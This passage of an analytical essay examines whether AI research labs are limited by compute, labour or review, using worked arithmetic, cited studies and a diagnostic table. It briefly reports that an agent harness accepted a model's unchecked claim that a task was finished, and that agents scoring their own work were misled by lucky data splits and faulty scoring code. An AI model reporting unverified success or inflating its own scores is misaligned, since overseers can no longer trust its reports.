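Some projects need no experiment compute. An analyst can study published data, or a company can let many analysts work on the results of one large run. Suppose such projects yield 10% of a laboratory's findings, and the other 90% can't increase because the chips are already in constant use. If the laboratory gives these projects ten times the labour and their output grows in proportion, total output rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times its old level.

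Assuming that output grows in proportion to labour is optimistic. If it grows only with the square root of labour, ten times the labour produces 3.2 times as many low-compute findings, and total findings rise to 1.22 times their original number. Raising the total to 1.9 times would then take a hundred times the labour. If AI systems do the work, their inference also uses chips that could otherwise run the experiments behind the other 90% of findings.

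The Shanghai laboratory published its records, and *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) later used a sample of them to test a new way of scheduling jobs, without anyone having to repeat six months of training. The study still needed some chips because the new scheduler relies on a language model.

Researchers can also improve an AI system without retraining it. Meng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to improve the software that lets a fixed model use tools and carry out tasks. Opus 5 read the records of failed tasks and found, for example, that the software sometimes accepted the model's report that it had finished without checking it. Its changes raised the model's score on a test of command-line tasks from 30% to 41%. This took no training, but running the model on the tasks again took chip time. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite, and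 later versions did about equally well.

Existing data can run out in a similar way, because researchers can answer only some questions with each dataset. A thousand more analysts could propose new formulas for Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations, for example, but they would still need the companies' unpublished accounts to find out how much compute each company used for research each year.

Opinions differ on how much researchers can still learn from old results. One of Forethought's interviewees argued that past experiments give limited guidance for future research. The interviews also included the suggestion that AI systems could review the entire research literature, which no person can do, and spread ideas between fields. Both views may be right if a wider search mostly finds ideas that still need testing.

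Repeated analysis also makes false findings more likely, since some patterns will appear by chance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw a similar problem when their agents chose how to score their own work. Performance fell slightly between 24 and 72 hours, from 56.8 to 56.3. When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, performance rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. They concluded that lucky data splits and faulty scoring code had misled the agents. A company with many automated analysts could hold back part of each dataset to check their findings.

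Checking existing records may not be enough to establish cause. Models trained on more code may be better at mathematics, but they may also be newer and larger. To find out whether the code made the difference, researchers have to train two models that differ only in the amount of code in their training data. Analysis can help researchers choose smaller or better runs, but the company still needs chips for them.

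### How to tell what limits a laboratory

Compute, labour and review leave different signs in a laboratory's records. They also respond differently when the laboratory adds chips or researchers.

| Limit | What the records show | With more chips | With more researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips are busy with valuable runs, and more such runs are ready to start | More findings | A longer queue |
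| Labour | Chips are idle or doing low-value work, while good ideas wait for someone to code them | More idle chips | More findings |
| Review | Finished runs and code wait for someone to check them or decide what comes next | More unchecked results | More unchecked results, unless the newcomers can review |

To tell whether compute is short, a laboratory should record when each run is ready, when it starts, when it ends and when someone acts on the result. Long delays before a run starts suggest too little compute or poor scheduling, and long delays after it ends suggest slow review. Queues and high utilisation are not enough evidence of a shortage, because Princeton had long queues while its chips were underused, and a company can keep its chips busy with experiments that hardly matter.

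An experiment that changed one input at a time would be more convincing. A company could give randomly chosen teams more chips for a few months and count how many of their findings others can replicate. It could run the same test with extra AI researchers or extra reviewers.

Meng and colleagues ran a small version of this test with two AI models on two benchmarks, doubling the budget for chips and other services from $500 to $1,000. The budget excluded the agents' own inference. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 0.03, and the fourth fell by 0.06. No run spent the full $1,000. Each score came from a single run, so chance could explain much of these differences, but money for experiments does not seem to have been the main constraint.

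The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also left money unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it, and they finished with hours to spare. In both studies, the agents seem to have lacked the judgement to use the resources they had. That lack of judgement is a shortage of skilled labour, even though a company could run as many copies of the agents as it liked.

What limits output can also change as a laboratory improves. In the invented laboratory, better planning raised output to about 37 projects a month, after subtracting the compute used for inference. If one research lead has to approve every result and needs a full day for each, the laboratory can still finish only 20 a month. The other 17 would be added to a backlog each month, and buying more chips would make the backlog grow faster.
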